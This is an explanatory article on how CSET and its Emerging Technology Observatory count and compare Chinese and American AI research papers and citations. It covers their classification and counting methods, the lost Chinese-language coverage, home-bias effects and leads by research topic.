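# CSET and Emerging Technology Observatory counts of Chinese and American AI research

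## How do CSET and ETO count a country's AI papers?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organisation within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It opened in 2019 and, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), soon became the world's largest research organisation working on AI policy. Among other things, it measures how many AI papers each country's institutions produce and how often other researchers cite them. These counts are a common source for the claim that China has caught up with or passed the United States in AI research.

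Since 2022, CSET has also run the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a free public data platform. According to CSET's *Emerging Technology Observatory* page, ETO has eight public tools, including three that help compare countries' research. The Country Activity Tracker puts countries side by side on AI research, patents and private investment. The Research Almanac shows trends by topic. ETO's *Map of Science* sorts the world's literature into about 91,000 research clusters. An algorithm forms the clusters from citations and similarities in titles and abstracts, according to ETO's *Documentation*.

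All three tools draw on one database, the Merged Academic Corpus (MAC), which holds records of more than 280 million scholarly articles. Commercial licences prevent CSET from releasing the raw data, so outsiders can look up the totals and download some derived datasets, but they cannot recount a country's papers from the original records.

### Collecting papers and removing duplicates

To see where a national total comes from, suppose two researchers at the University of Texas and one at a university in Beijing write a paper on image recognition. They post it in 2023 on arXiv, a free repository where scientists share papers before or alongside formal publication, and present it at a conference in 2024.

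A paper will probably reach CSET several times. ETO's *Documentation* of the corpus names five current sources: The Lens, a commercial database; OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two large open ones; arXiv; and Papers with Code, a free platform for machine-learning papers. Software collects new records every week. Each peer-reviewed article, working paper or preprint adds one to the total, so a paper from a leading conference counts the same as an unreviewed preprint.

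To avoid counting the same work twice, CSET's software strips punctuation, accents, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts, then looks for matches. It treats two records as one article if they agree on at least two of four items: title, abstract, reference list and DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper. One item is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also match. A final check catches papers from the same year with almost identical wording. If the Texas and Beijing authors keep their title for the conference, the software merges the records and gives the article the earliest date, 2023.

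If the paper's authors had changed its title and rewritten its abstract, it could have stayed in the corpus as two articles. ETO acknowledges that matching works less well when records contain little information or a title appears in several languages. Leftover duplicates raise both countries' totals, and it is unclear whose total they raise more.

### Deciding which papers are about AI

Authors who post on arXiv choose subject tags, and volunteer editors correct them where necessary. CSET used these tagged papers to train a classifier, a model that predicts from a title and abstract whether a paper belongs under AI. It then ran the classifier on the other articles in the corpus that date from 2010 or later and have an English title or abstract. Separate models identify papers on computer vision, language processing and robotics, and a paper that gets any of those labels also gets the AI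 label, even if the first classifier didn't label it AI.

In *Identifying AI Research* (2023), Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham tested the classifier on 234,353 arXiv papers held back from training, 37,136 of them about AI. It had 89 percent precision (the share of papers labelled AI that were about AI) and 87 percent recall (the share of AI papers that it found). It therefore missed roughly 4,800 AI papers and wrongly labelled about 4,000 others as AI. These errors nearly cancel, so its total was only about 2 percent too low.

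That balance may not hold outside arXiv. The classifier recognised 81 percent of 88,305 papers from thirteen leading AI conferences as AI research. Some of the misses are understandable, such as a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace. But it also missed a paper on optimisation algorithms, a topic closer to the core of the field, from NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

Schoeberl and colleagues also compared the classifier with three other ways of finding AI research. Keyword search looks for terms such as "deep learning" in English and Chinese. Field matching compares a paper's text with descriptions of academic fields. The cluster method labels every paper in a research cluster as AI if most papers in that cluster are. The researchers applied all four methods to 72 million papers from 2010 onwards, when the corpus still held a large Chinese-language database.

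| Method | Papers labelled AI | With a Chinese institution | With an American institution | Conference papers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 44% | 13% | 50% |
| Field matching | 2.72 million | 41% | 13% | 44% |
| arXiv classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 14% | 81% |
| Research clusters | 1.73 million | 35% | 13% | 76% |

The Chinese share varies by nine percentage points depending on the method, while the American share hardly changes. Part of the gap between keyword search and the classifier arises because the classifier processes only English text. CSET's chosen method, the classifier, therefore gives a lower Chinese share than keyword search would, but keyword search missed half of the conference papers. It is unknown whether the classifier's mistakes on English text favour either country.

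### Assigning papers to countries

CSET assigns a paper to a country based on the institution listed for each author, regardless of the author's nationality. Papers that a Chinese citizen publishes while at the University of Texas count toward the American total. If she moves to an institution in Beijing, her later papers count toward the Chinese total, while her earlier ones remain in the American total.

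ETO's tools and CSET's analyses use full counting, in which a country gets one whole paper if at least one author works at an institution there. ETO's *Documentation* of the Almanac includes an example like the invented one, the paper by two authors in Texas and one in Beijing. Under full counting, that paper counts as one American paper and one Chinese paper, and the second Texas author does not add to the American count. Under fractional counting, it would add two thirds of a paper to the American total and one third to the Chinese total.

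The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that publishes its own comparison of countries' technology research, uses fractional counting. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* defends full counting by arguing that outsiders cannot observe how much each co-author contributed. That is a fair point, but splitting credit equally is no more arbitrary than giving every co-author full credit.

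Counting joint papers in full for both countries somewhat favors the United States in the comparison of highly cited AI papers from 2021. CSET found that joint papers by Chinese and American institutions made up 28 percent of America's highly cited AI papers that year and about 17 percent of China's. If each joint paper counted as half a paper for each country, the American total would fall by 14 percent and the Chinese total by 8 or 9 percent.

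To decide what counts as a country, ETO follows the international list of country codes, which gives Hong Kong and Macau their own codes. ETO warns that special administrative regions may or may not appear separately in the data. When Hong Kong's universities appear separately, the Chinese total doesn't include their papers.

### Scoring citations

CSET counts the citations a paper has received from other articles in the corpus and ranks the paper against everything published in the same year. A paper at the 90th percentile has more citations than about 90 percent of that year's articles. Comparing papers within one year keeps older ones from ranking higher just because they have had longer to collect citations.

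This ranking covers every discipline at once, and disciplines differ in how heavily they cite. The Almanac's "top-cited" switch appears to use a narrower comparison group. For 2019 to 2024, ETO lists 59,577 top-cited AI articles with Chinese authors, or 33 percent of the top-cited set. The whole set must therefore contain about 180,000 articles, a tenth of the roughly 1.8 million AI articles in the Almanac for those years. This is consistent with a top 10 percent drawn from AI papers alone. A country's total of "highly cited" AI papers can therefore depend on whether they are compared with all of science or only with other AI research.

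### The loss of Chinese-language papers

The corpus omits many papers by Chinese researchers. Earlier versions included China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese-language scholarship. In July 2022, CSET published *Counting AI Research*, in which Daniel Chou compared trends in AI papers with and without CNKI. According to CSET's summary, he found that China's lead in number of papers was larger than many English-language sources implied.

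Figures that Schoeberl and colleagues published a year later, with CNKI still in the corpus, give a rough upper limit on how much the database could affect the classifier's results. Of the papers that the classifier labelled as AI, 19 percent had a Chinese title or abstract as well as an English one. If all of these came from Chinese institutions and disappeared along with CNKI, the Chinese share of AI papers would drop from 38 percent to about 23 percent, and the American share would rise from 14 to about 17 percent. The true effect on these papers should be smaller, because some of them also appear in other databases. But the calculation leaves out papers with no English text, which the classifier did not process.

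CSET no longer has access to CNKI, which ETO attributes to Chinese policies. Many other organisations outside China have also lost access. Because so few Chinese-language papers remained, ETO limited the Almanac to articles with an English title or abstract, and it advises against using the tool to draw definitive conclusions about China's overall output. ETO's *Documentation* of the Country Activity Tracker carries a similar warning. The missing papers lower the Chinese total but barely affect the American one.

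The missing papers are not a random sample of Chinese research. When CSET counted AI papers by authors at China's Ministry of Public Security between 2010 and 2020, it found more in Chinese than in the rest of its corpus, which was mostly English. Research for the police is one area the present totals probably understate.

CSET can count a citation only if the citing article is in its corpus, so it also misses citations from excluded Chinese-language journals. Those citations would have gone to papers from both countries. If researchers who write in Chinese cite Chinese papers more than American ones, Chinese papers lose more citations. Excluding these journals could still raise China's average citations per paper, because the excluded papers may be ones that few people outside China read or cite.

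### Recent years and unknown countries

Databases take time to record new papers and their details, so ETO regards its data for the latest two years as possibly incomplete. *Country AI Activity Metrics*, the ETO dataset behind the Country Activity Tracker, flags years with incomplete publication counts. It has no such flag for citation counts, although ETO expects them to be incomplete too.

The delay makes both countries' recent totals too low. If records arrive equally late for both, the delay does not change the ratio between them in any one year. But a total over several years gives too little weight to the most recent ones, and this lowers China's total proportionally more, because the Almanac shows its output growing faster.

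Other papers have no recorded country. About 21 percent of all articles in the corpus have no author data, and CSET cannot assign a country to 28 percent of the distinct organisations in its records. Schoeberl and colleagues had no country for 18 percent of the papers that the classifier labelled as AI in 2023. These papers count toward the world total but not toward any country's, so the Chinese and American shares come out too low.

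Missing country data may lower the American count more than the Chinese one, but the evidence is weak. No country was known for 35 percent of arXiv papers, compared with 23 percent of the whole corpus, and far more arXiv papers had an American institution (25 percent) than a Chinese one (9 percent). But those figures include physics and mathematics, and a conference record can supply an affiliation that the arXiv version lacks.

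### The update of October 2025

ETO tried to narrow this gap in October 2025. Until then, it had mostly relied on its suppliers to identify each author's institution. CSET's own software now reads the affiliation in the source data and matches it to an institution and a country. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports that this change added more than 3.5 million country affiliations. Some publication counts fell because the software also corrected wrong affiliations.

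The 3.5 million figure covers all of science, and one paper can gain several affiliations, so it is not a count of extra AI papers. ETO did not divide the figure between China and the United States in its announcement, so the added affiliations could shift the comparison in favor of either country.

In the same update, ETO dropped Web of Science, a commercial index owned by Clarivate, as part of a move towards open data. This removed roughly 7 percent of the publications in the corpus. ETO checked the loss and found it fairly even across regions and fields, with no notable effect on aggregate figures. If that holds for AI papers from China and the United States, both totals fell by a similar proportion and the ratio between them barely changed. Small differences could still change which country leads in a topic where the two are nearly level.

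Totals published before and after the update are not directly comparable, because a country's count for the same year can differ between the two versions.

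## Which country publishes more AI research, and whose is cited more?

Chinese institutions publish far more AI papers than American ones and, by ETO's current count, a larger number of highly cited papers. The average American paper still receives more citations. CSET and ETO publications have differed on the highly cited papers. One reported that China drew level with the United States in 2019, another that it pulled ahead in 2016, and a third that it was still behind for 2017 to 2022 as a whole.

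### Four comparisons

The earliest of these, CSET's brief *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, counts AI papers from 2010 to 2019 that rank in the top 5 percent by citations. Chinese institutions had half as many of these papers as American institutions in 2010, but just as many by 2019. The brief also counts papers at 13 leading AI conferences, where reviewers choose the papers before anyone can cite them. Between 2010 and 2019, China's share of conference papers rose from 13 to 31 percent, while the American share fell from 55 to 51 percent.

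CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* repeated the citation comparison with data up to 2021 and a looser cutoff, the top 10 percent. This time China overtook the United States in 2016. Papers written jointly by Chinese and American researchers made up 28 percent of America's highly cited papers in 2021 and 17 percent of China's, so China must have had roughly 1.65 times as many highly cited papers as the United States that year.

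The Emerging Technology Observatory's 2024 report *The state of global AI research* covers about 1.2 million papers from 2017 to 2022. Of these, 25 percent had Chinese authors and 18 percent had American authors. Among the most-cited 10 percent, 36 percent had American authors and 31 percent had Chinese authors.

In the ETO Almanac, which now covers 2019 to 2024, China leads the United States in both total AI papers and highly cited ones. China has 459,932 papers (25 percent of the total) and the United States has 261,681 (14 percent). China has 33 percent of the highly cited papers and the United States has 24 percent.

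| Comparison | Years | Cutoff for "highly cited" | Languages covered | Who leads in highly cited papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET brief | 2010–2019 | Top 5%, ranked against computer science papers | English and Chinese | Level in 2019 |
| CSET update | 2010–2021 | Top 10%, ranked within subject fields | English and Chinese | China from 2016 |
| ETO post | 2017–2022 | Top 10% of each year's AI papers | English title or abstract required | United States, 36% to 31% |
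| ETO Almanac | 2019–2024 | Top 10%, apparently of AI papers | English title or abstract required | China, 33% to 24% |

### Why the answers conflict

The two CSET dates, 2019 and 2016, probably differ because of the cutoff. CSET also switched from research clusters to the classifier to find AI papers, but that should matter less. Schoeberl and colleagues tried both methods on the same corpus and got about 2.7 Chinese papers for every American one each time.

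A stricter citation cutoff tends to favor the United States. In the current Almanac, China has 1.76 papers for every American one overall, but only 1.38 among highly cited papers. In an extreme case, *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) attributes 43.9 percent of the top 1 percent of AI papers from 2000 to 2021 to the United States and 10.9 percent to China. Part of that gap arises because the study starts in 2000, when China published little, and assigns each paper to the country of its last author. In its data, the United States leads even in total papers.

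The conflict between CSET's update and ETO's 2024 post is harder to resolve. Both use the top 10 percent. CSET found China ahead for 2018 to 2022 as a whole, and ETO's period adds only 2017, so the passage of time cannot explain the difference.

One likely cause is that CSET's update drew on CNKI, while ETO's post left out papers published only in Chinese. ETO's 2024 shares of all AI papers, 25 and 18 percent, are close to the 23 and 17 percent estimated earlier for a corpus without CNKI. Leaving out Chinese-language journals could therefore account for most of the difference in volume. It probably affected the highly cited papers less, since articles in those journals are less likely to be cited often in a mostly English corpus.

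The comparison group also changed. CSET ranked papers within their subject fields, while ETO ranked AI papers only against other AI papers. If AI papers collect more citations than most computer science papers, more than a tenth of them will clear a cutoff set for the whole field, and this looser cutoff helps China. Both analyses used full counting, so the rule for assigning papers to countries did not change, although the affiliation records behind it may have. CSET and ETO have not published the figures needed to calculate how much each difference contributed.

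Our World in Data, a website that republishes the country totals behind ETO's Country Activity Tracker, has changed its description of them. In October 2025, its *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) described the series as covering English- and Chinese-language work. By April 2026, its *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) described it as covering only papers with an English title or abstract. A difference between the totals in the two editions may therefore reflect coverage rather than research output.

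### Did China overtake the United States after 2022?

ETO's 2024 post and the current Almanac are much more alike. Both require English text, use full counting and appear to rank AI papers against one another. China may have moved ahead in the meantime, but these similarities are not enough to establish that.

The numbers partly support this. The top 10 percent of 1.2 million papers is 120,000, so the 2024 shares work out to about 43,000 highly cited American papers and 37,000 Chinese ones. The current American total is almost the same, at 43,026, while the Chinese total has grown by about 60 percent, to 59,577.

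Newer papers account for only part of the difference. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains that the 2026 edition also uses more accurate author affiliations and a new classification of research fields, which came with the October 2025 data update. Older papers have also kept gaining citations, so some that were in the top 10 percent in 2024 may have given way to others.

A rough calculation suggests that these revisions mattered. Based on ETO's totals and growth rates, about half of the papers in the current edition date from 2023 and 2024. If the American share of highly cited papers from 2019 to 2022 was still 36 percent, it would have had to fall to about 12 percent in 2023 and 2024 to bring the six-year figure down to 24 percent. The share was probably slipping before 2023, so the actual drop may have been less sharp, but the two new years still seem unlikely to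 account for the whole decline from 36 to 24 percent.

Only ETO could settle the matter, by recalculating 2017 to 2022 with the new data. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used an intermediate edition of the data, covering 2018 to 2023, but it described AI safety research, a small part of the field, so it does not help date the change for AI as a whole. Using the open database OpenAlex, the commentator Dror Poleg separately found China ahead in highly cited AI articles by 2022. This makes it more plausible that China already led in some of the years for which ETO's 2024 post put the United States ahead overall.

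### More highly cited papers, but a lower rate

China's lead in highly cited papers comes from its larger output. In the current ETO data, 13.0 percent of Chinese papers are highly cited (59,577 of 459,932), compared with 16.4 percent of American ones (43,026 of 261,681). At the American rate, China would have about 16,000 more highly cited papers.

Both countries exceed the world average, which is 10 percent by definition. The shares in ETO's 2024 post imply that about 20 percent of American papers and 12 percent of Chinese papers were highly cited in 2017 to 2022. On these figures, the gap has since narrowed mainly because the American rate fell, although the changes in the data affect this comparison too.

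A country can also have a high rate without being the leader. The United Kingdom's rate is 18.2 percent, higher than America's, but it has only 14,042 highly cited papers. The total is a better measure of how much influential work a country produces than the rate, which better reflects a typical paper.

The gap in average citations is wider, at 33.9 per American paper and 22.3 per Chinese paper. This overstates the difference because Chinese papers are newer on average and have had less time to collect citations. China's annual output grew by 119 percent between 2019 and 2024, while America's grew by 35 percent. The share of highly cited papers largely avoids this problem if ETO ranks each paper against others from the same year, as it did in 2024.

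The averages also depend heavily on a small number of highly cited papers, which receive about three quarters of all citations to American papers and two thirds of those to Chinese papers. Without them, the great majority of papers remain, and the averages drop to about 10.5 citations for American papers and 8.5 for Chinese papers. China leads in total citations, with about 10.3 million to America's 8.9 million.

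### Citations from home

All of these comparisons treat a citation as a sign that a paper was useful, wherever the citation comes from. If researchers favor work from their own country, a country with many researchers could have higher citation counts without having much influence elsewhere.

Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured this home bias for articles published between 2000 and 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals. For each country, they calculated:

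home bias = share of its citations that come from home − its share of the world's papers

Home bias is the share of a country's citations that come from home, minus the share that would come from home if researchers paid no attention to nationality. Chinese papers received 57.2 percent of their citations from China, which produced about 15 percent of the world's papers, so their home bias was 42.3 percentage points. American papers received 37.1 percent of their citations from home, and their home bias was 15.9 points.

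China had the largest home bias in 18 of the 20 fields that Qiu and colleagues studied, including computer science. Iran's was larger in space science, and Brazil's was larger in pharmacology. China's distance from other countries and the difference in language did not explain the result. When the researchers discounted the excess home citations, China fell from second to fourth in total citations, behind the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

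The study by Qiu and colleagues is limited evidence about AI because it did not report a separate result for the field and counted citations only to journal articles, while much of the best-known AI research appears at conferences or as preprints. CSET's brief, which has more direct evidence, found that highly cited Chinese AI papers got 35 percent of their citations from outside China, and that the number of foreign citations was rising. American papers still received more citations from abroad.

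If 35 percent of the citations came from abroad, 65 percent came from China. Chinese institutions contributed to about 35 percent of AI papers from 2010 onwards, according to the cluster method CSET used for the brief, which puts the home bias at around 30 points. This estimate is crude because it compares citations to highly cited papers with China's share of all AI papers. It suggests that home bias in AI is large, though perhaps smaller than in Chinese science generally, since China produces so much of the world's AI research that many citations would come from there anyway.

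Some of the excess may also be deserved. Chinese researchers might cite one another because they work on similar problems or hear about each other's results sooner. Qiu and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, but they found that, in countries with a home bias, domestic citations were less likely than foreign ones to come from papers on a related topic, so the excess is probably not all deserved.

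Home bias is large enough to affect which country leads in total citations. Applying the two countries' discounts from *Paper tiger?* to the Almanac would reduce China's total from 10.3 million to about 5.9 million and America's from 8.9 million to about 7.5 million, putting the United States ahead. With the 30-point estimate for Chinese AI papers, China would have about 7.2 million, almost the same as the United States. Finding out how many Chinese papers would drop out of the top 10 percent would require ranking AI papers by their foreign citations alone.

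### Papers with authors in both countries

Papers written jointly by Chinese and American institutions count toward both countries' totals. They made up 24 percent of each country's highly cited AI papers in 2019, according to the CSET brief. CSET's shares for 2021 use a different cutoff, so comparing the two years does not show a trend.

Judging by CSET's figures, American co-authors do not explain China's rise. Leaving out joint US-Chinese papers from 2021 would increase China's lead from about 1.65 to 1.9 highly cited papers for every American one. CSET also found that much of China's gain on the United States came from papers without any foreign co-authors.

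International papers tend to receive more citations, especially for China. Across all fields from 2010 to 2022, 33 percent of China's papers with foreign co-authors were highly cited, compared with 10 percent of its other papers. In AI, AlShebli and colleagues compared matched groups of papers and found that joint US-Chinese work received more citations in the first two years after publication than either country's work without the other.

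Joint papers may be cited more because the research is better. Colleagues in both countries are also likely to notice and cite them, so they may benefit from home bias twice. The strongest researchers may find it easiest to attract foreign partners, in which case their papers would have been cited often anyway.

### What other databases show

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey, uses OpenAlex data to count English-language AI papers within computer science. Like CSET, it uses full counting. China had 17.8 percent of the papers from 2024 and the United States had 7.3 percent. China also had a larger share of citations, 20.6 percent compared with 12.6 percent for the United States. Dividing each country's share of citations by its share of papers gives the United States about 1.5 times as many citations per paper as China, very close to the ratio in the Almanac.

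These shares are quite uncertain because the country was unknown for 39.3 percent of the papers, more than the Chinese and American shares combined. The AI Index also lists the 100 most cited AI papers of each year. American institutions contributed to 64 of them in 2021 and 46 in 2024, while the Chinese number rose from 33 to 41. The American lead therefore shrank from 31 papers to 5.

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) reports results more favorable to China. It also uses OpenAlex, but with fractional counting. In its provisional figures for 2025, China had 35.9 percent of AI papers and the United States had 12.0 percent. China had about 48 percent of high-impact papers, and the United States had 13 or 14 percent.

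Hung also concludes that China overtook the United States in citations per paper around 2018 or 2019. This contradicts both the Almanac and the AI Index, and his figures for recent years look doubtful. He reports an average of about 38 citations for Chinese papers published in 2025, although those papers had been out for only months. The Almanac's average is 22.3 for Chinese papers from 2019 to 2024, which had much longer to be cited.

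## In which areas of AI does each country lead?

China's lead over the United States is largest in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. China also leads in robotics. The United States leads in the number of highly cited papers on natural language processing, which deals with text and speech, and on AI safety. China publishes far more papers on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but has only a slight lead in the number of highly cited ones.

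### Current figures by topic

The ETO Almanac covers each topic separately for 2019 to 2024. ETO appears to count the top 10 percent of papers within each topic as highly cited, so a robotics paper is compared only with other robotics papers.

| Topic | Share of all papers (China / US) | Share of highly cited papers (China / US) | Share of the country's own papers that are highly cited (China / US) |
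|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 35% / 11% | 44% / 20% | 12.6% / 18.0% |
| Robotics | 26% / 15% | 34% / 25% | 13.1% / 16.0% |
| Large language models | 29% / 15% | 24% / 22% | 8.4% / 14.2% |
| Autonomy | 19% / 18% | 26% / 26% | 13.5% / 14.9% |
| Natural language processing | 18% / 15% | 20% / 26% | 11.2% / 17.4% |
| AI safety | 12% / 21% | 16% / 30% | 13.5% / 13.9% |

As in AI overall, American papers are more likely to be highly cited in all six topics, so where China leads, it does so by publishing more. This is clearest in language models. By ETO's count, China has almost twice as many papers on them as the United States (37,377 to 19,925), but only about 10 percent more highly cited ones. A Chinese paper on language models is less likely to be highly cited than the average paper on the subject. Chinese papers on the topic are also newer on average, because China's output grew by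 691 percent over the period and America's by 288 percent. If ETO ranks all six years together, this may explain part of the gap, since newer papers have had less time to be cited.

In natural language processing, the United States has 5,187 highly cited papers and China has 3,864, according to ETO. China publishes more papers in the field overall, but its lead may be recent, since ETO found American researchers slightly ahead for 2017 to 2022. Large language models can have a different leader because the topic is not simply a part of natural language processing. China, for example, has more papers under large language models than under natural language processing.

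AI safety is the one topic where the two countries' papers are about equally likely to be highly cited. The United States leads because it has published more papers, 11,829 to China's 6,772 on ETO's *AI safety* page. Its lead is probably shrinking, since Chinese output grew by 365 percent and American output by 66 percent. ETO defines AI safety very broadly, to include security and related concerns, and uses a model that sometimes mislabels papers, so the figures are weak evidence about any one kind of safety research.

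The United States also publishes more on medical uses of AI. ETO counts nearly 200,000 papers on the subject, 21 percent of them with American authors and 15 percent with Chinese authors.

### How much of China's lead is computer vision?

Computer vision makes up 44 percent of China's AI papers and 24 percent of America's. Excluding computer vision, China has 1.3 AI papers for every American one, compared with 1.76 overall.

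Computer vision has a larger effect on China's lead in highly cited papers. China has 25,365 highly cited computer vision papers and the United States has 11,242, a difference of about 14,100. China's lead in highly cited AI papers of all kinds is about 16,600, so its lead outside computer vision is roughly 2,500 papers, or about 8 percent.

This subtraction is rough, because the top 10 percent of computer vision papers are not exactly the same as the computer vision papers in the top 10 percent of AI. In both countries, computer vision papers receive more citations than the average AI paper, so more than a tenth of them are probably in the top 10 percent of AI. Subtracting those additional papers would make China's lead in the rest of AI even smaller.

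### A near tie in autonomy

ETO counts 595 highly cited American papers and 590 Chinese ones in autonomy, its category for self-driving technology and systems in which several agents work together. A gap of five papers is too small to mean much. If ETO counts Hong Kong separately, adding papers from Hong Kong universities to the Chinese total could reverse the order.

The American papers average 143 citations and the Chinese ones 120. Most of this difference comes from the 32 American papers that Google contributed to, which average 477 citations. Without them, the American average would be about 124.

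The six-year totals also don't show how quickly China's output has grown. It published 268 percent more papers on autonomy in 2024 than in 2019, while the United States published 28 percent more. If both countries' output grew steadily, China published about 1,100 papers on autonomy in 2024 and the United States about 750.

### How the Map of Science groups papers

The Almanac's topics are broad. Computer vision, for example, includes both medical scans and face recognition. The roughly 91,000 clusters in ETO's Map of Science are much narrower, and nobody has to define their topics in advance.

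The original Map connected two papers only if one cited the other. The 2025 version also connects papers with similar titles and abstracts. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. ETO uses a multilingual model, so a Chinese and an English abstract on the same subject can match.

The Leiden algorithm then searches for the grouping with the highest modularity, a measure that is high when papers have many connections within their own cluster and few to papers outside it.

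The algorithm is partly random, so two runs can put the same paper in different clusters. To make the results more stable, ETO runs it five times and ignores a citation link if the two papers it connects share a cluster in fewer than three runs. It also sets aside papers that are very new or have too few citation links, then runs the algorithm again on the rest. Finally, it breaks up clusters of fewer than 50 papers and moves their papers, along with those it set aside, to the clusters they are most strongly connected to.

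ETO measures a country's share of a cluster as the percentage of the cluster's papers from the past five years that have at least one author at an institution in that country. A country can be the top producer with well under half of the papers, and citations do not affect this ranking.

The Map's AI filter is also loose. ETO includes any cluster in which at least 10 percent of recent papers are about AI, so most papers in an "AI cluster" may be about something else. The cluster method that Schoeberl and colleagues tested required a majority.

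Some clusters have no single topic, because researchers may also cite one another when they use the same method, write in the same language or know each other professionally. In the original Map, a citation could also pull papers on unrelated subjects into one cluster. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* gives this as the reason for adding text similarity.

According to the same announcement, the new clusters do not match the old ones one-to-one. Suppose an old cluster on face recognition was 40 percent Chinese and the closest new one is 60 percent Chinese. The difference could come from China publishing more or from the new method moving American papers to other clusters. The current Map has a similar limitation because ETO adds papers about once a month but does not split or merge clusters as fields change until it rebuilds the whole Map.

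### What the clusters have shown

In its brief on high-impact research, CSET used the older, citation-based clusters to find each country's specialisms between 2010 and 2019. It looked for clusters with a disproportionate share of a country's highly cited papers and papers at leading conferences. For China, these clusters covered general computer vision and applications of AI to surveillance and industry.

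The American clusters covered new methods in deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. These methods included transformers, the network design behind today's language models, and deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. AI ethics and safety were also prominent.

In a separate study of English-language papers, CSET estimated that surveillance tasks made up 6 percent of Chinese computer vision papers in both 2015 and 2019. Across all regions, the figure ranged from about 5 to 8 percent. China's large number of surveillance papers therefore seems to come mostly from the size of its computer vision research. But this study covered all papers, and surveillance could make up a larger share of the highly cited ones.

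These findings cover papers from 2019 or earlier. China is still strongest in computer vision, and the United States still leads in AI safety. But specializing in transformers has not given the United States a lasting lead in highly cited papers on language models.

One cluster in ETO's *What's hot in Chinese AI research?*, also from the older Map, covers graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections, such as the bonds in a molecule or the links in a social network. Of the cluster's 5,262 papers, 2,646 had Chinese authors and 1,474 had American authors.

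China clearly published the most papers, but they averaged 3.93 citations a year, compared with 10.17 for American papers. Multiplying each average by the country's number of papers puts the United States ahead in total citations, with about 15,000 a year to China's 10,400. The Map still covered Chinese-language research at the time, which may have lowered China's average.

In 2024, ETO used the Map to look for the most prominent areas of AI research. Its post, *Red-hot topics in AI research*, kept only clusters with at least 2,000 papers from the past five years that were growing faster than 90 percent of all clusters. Of nearly 86,000 clusters, 39 met both criteria, and 21 of those also met the 10 percent rule for AI. The post discusses 20 of those 21.

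Some of them cover core techniques, such as large language models and the diffusion models often used to generate images. Others are about diagnosing plant diseases, monitoring lithium-ion batteries or teaching schoolchildren about AI. Several concern safety and security, including gender bias in language models and ways to fool facial recognition.

China was the top producer in more than half of AI's prominent fields, according to CSET's *Inside the AI research boom* (2024), a short notice about press coverage of the ETO data. If those fields are the 20 clusters, China led in at least 11. This is roughly what one would expect from the country that publishes the most AI papers, especially since ETO selected the clusters for size and growth. The count does not show that China's papers in those clusters were the most cited, and it gives equal weight to a cluster on plant diseases and one on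 language models.

### Why CSET and ASPI disagreed

Two organisations can name different leaders even for the same topic and years. CSET compared its results for 2018 to 2022 with those of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), and both looked at papers in the top 10 percent by citations.

| | CSET | ASPI |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited machine learning papers | United States ahead | China ahead |
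| Highly cited language papers | United States ahead | About level |
| Source | Six combined databases, including CNKI and arXiv | Web of Science |
| How it found papers on a topic | Classification by field of study | Keywords in titles and abstracts |
| Credit for joint papers | Full counting | Fractional counting |
| Comparison group for citations | Papers in the same subject field | Papers that its keyword searches found in emerging technologies |

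CSET did not change these four things one at a time, so its comparison cannot show which of them mattered most. Other evidence gives some idea of their likely effects.

CSET's choice of sources probably favored the United States. CNKI added Chinese papers, but probably few that were highly cited. CSET also included arXiv, which has far more papers from American institutions than from Chinese ones.

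Keyword search probably helped China slightly in ASPI's results. In tests by Schoeberl and colleagues, China's share of AI papers was three percentage points higher with keyword search than with field matching, while the American share was the same with both.

Fractional counting lowers both countries' totals, but splitting joint US-Chinese papers equally could not have changed which country leads. Each country loses half a paper for every joint paper, so the gap between them stays the same. The order could change only if one country supplied more of the authors on those papers than the other, or lost more credit on papers written with third countries.

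The choice of comparison group could have favored either country. A machine learning paper may rank in the top 10 percent of its subject field but not of papers on emerging technologies, or the reverse. Which country gains depends on how many of each country's papers fall between the two cutoffs.

CSET found China ahead in highly cited AI research as a whole but behind in both machine learning and language. Computer vision could explain this, because it adds a lot to China's total in the current Almanac.

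More recent ASPI data put China well ahead in AI as a whole. *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies* (2025), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, reports that China has 30 percent of the AI publications in ASPI's top 10 percent and the United States has 18 percent. That is about 1.7 Chinese papers for every American one, compared with 1.4 in the Almanac. Fractional counting may explain some of the difference.

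## How has Washington used the findings?

CSET warns that its publication counts do not show which country leads in AI. A congressional commission, a think tank and several journalists have used the counts as evidence on that question. Most distinguished between the number of papers and citations, but they often didn't mention which years the data covered or that it lacked Chinese-language papers.

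### What CSET says the figures cannot show

Research is one input to new technology. Someone still has to turn findings into products, and companies and governments have to use those products. CSET therefore also looks at patents, investment, companies' capabilities and market shares, and governance when it judges how competitive a country is. It treats its AI paper counts as one piece of evidence and says they cannot establish who is winning an "AI race".

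Other indicators can show the United States ahead. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) includes ETO data on AI companies for 2014 to 2024. The United States had 9,500, with about $605 billion in investment, and China had 1,944, with about $86 billion. These figures may also be incomplete. ITIF also cites an estimate, based on a broad definition of AI firms, that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into such firms between 2000 and 2023.

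Other countries can also use published research. Google scientists introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper, and the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI later based its GLM language model on it. The paper counts toward the American total, but companies in both countries have built on it.

Companies and armed forces keep much of their research secret and never write up some of it. ETO can't know how much of this hidden research exists or how it would change the comparison.

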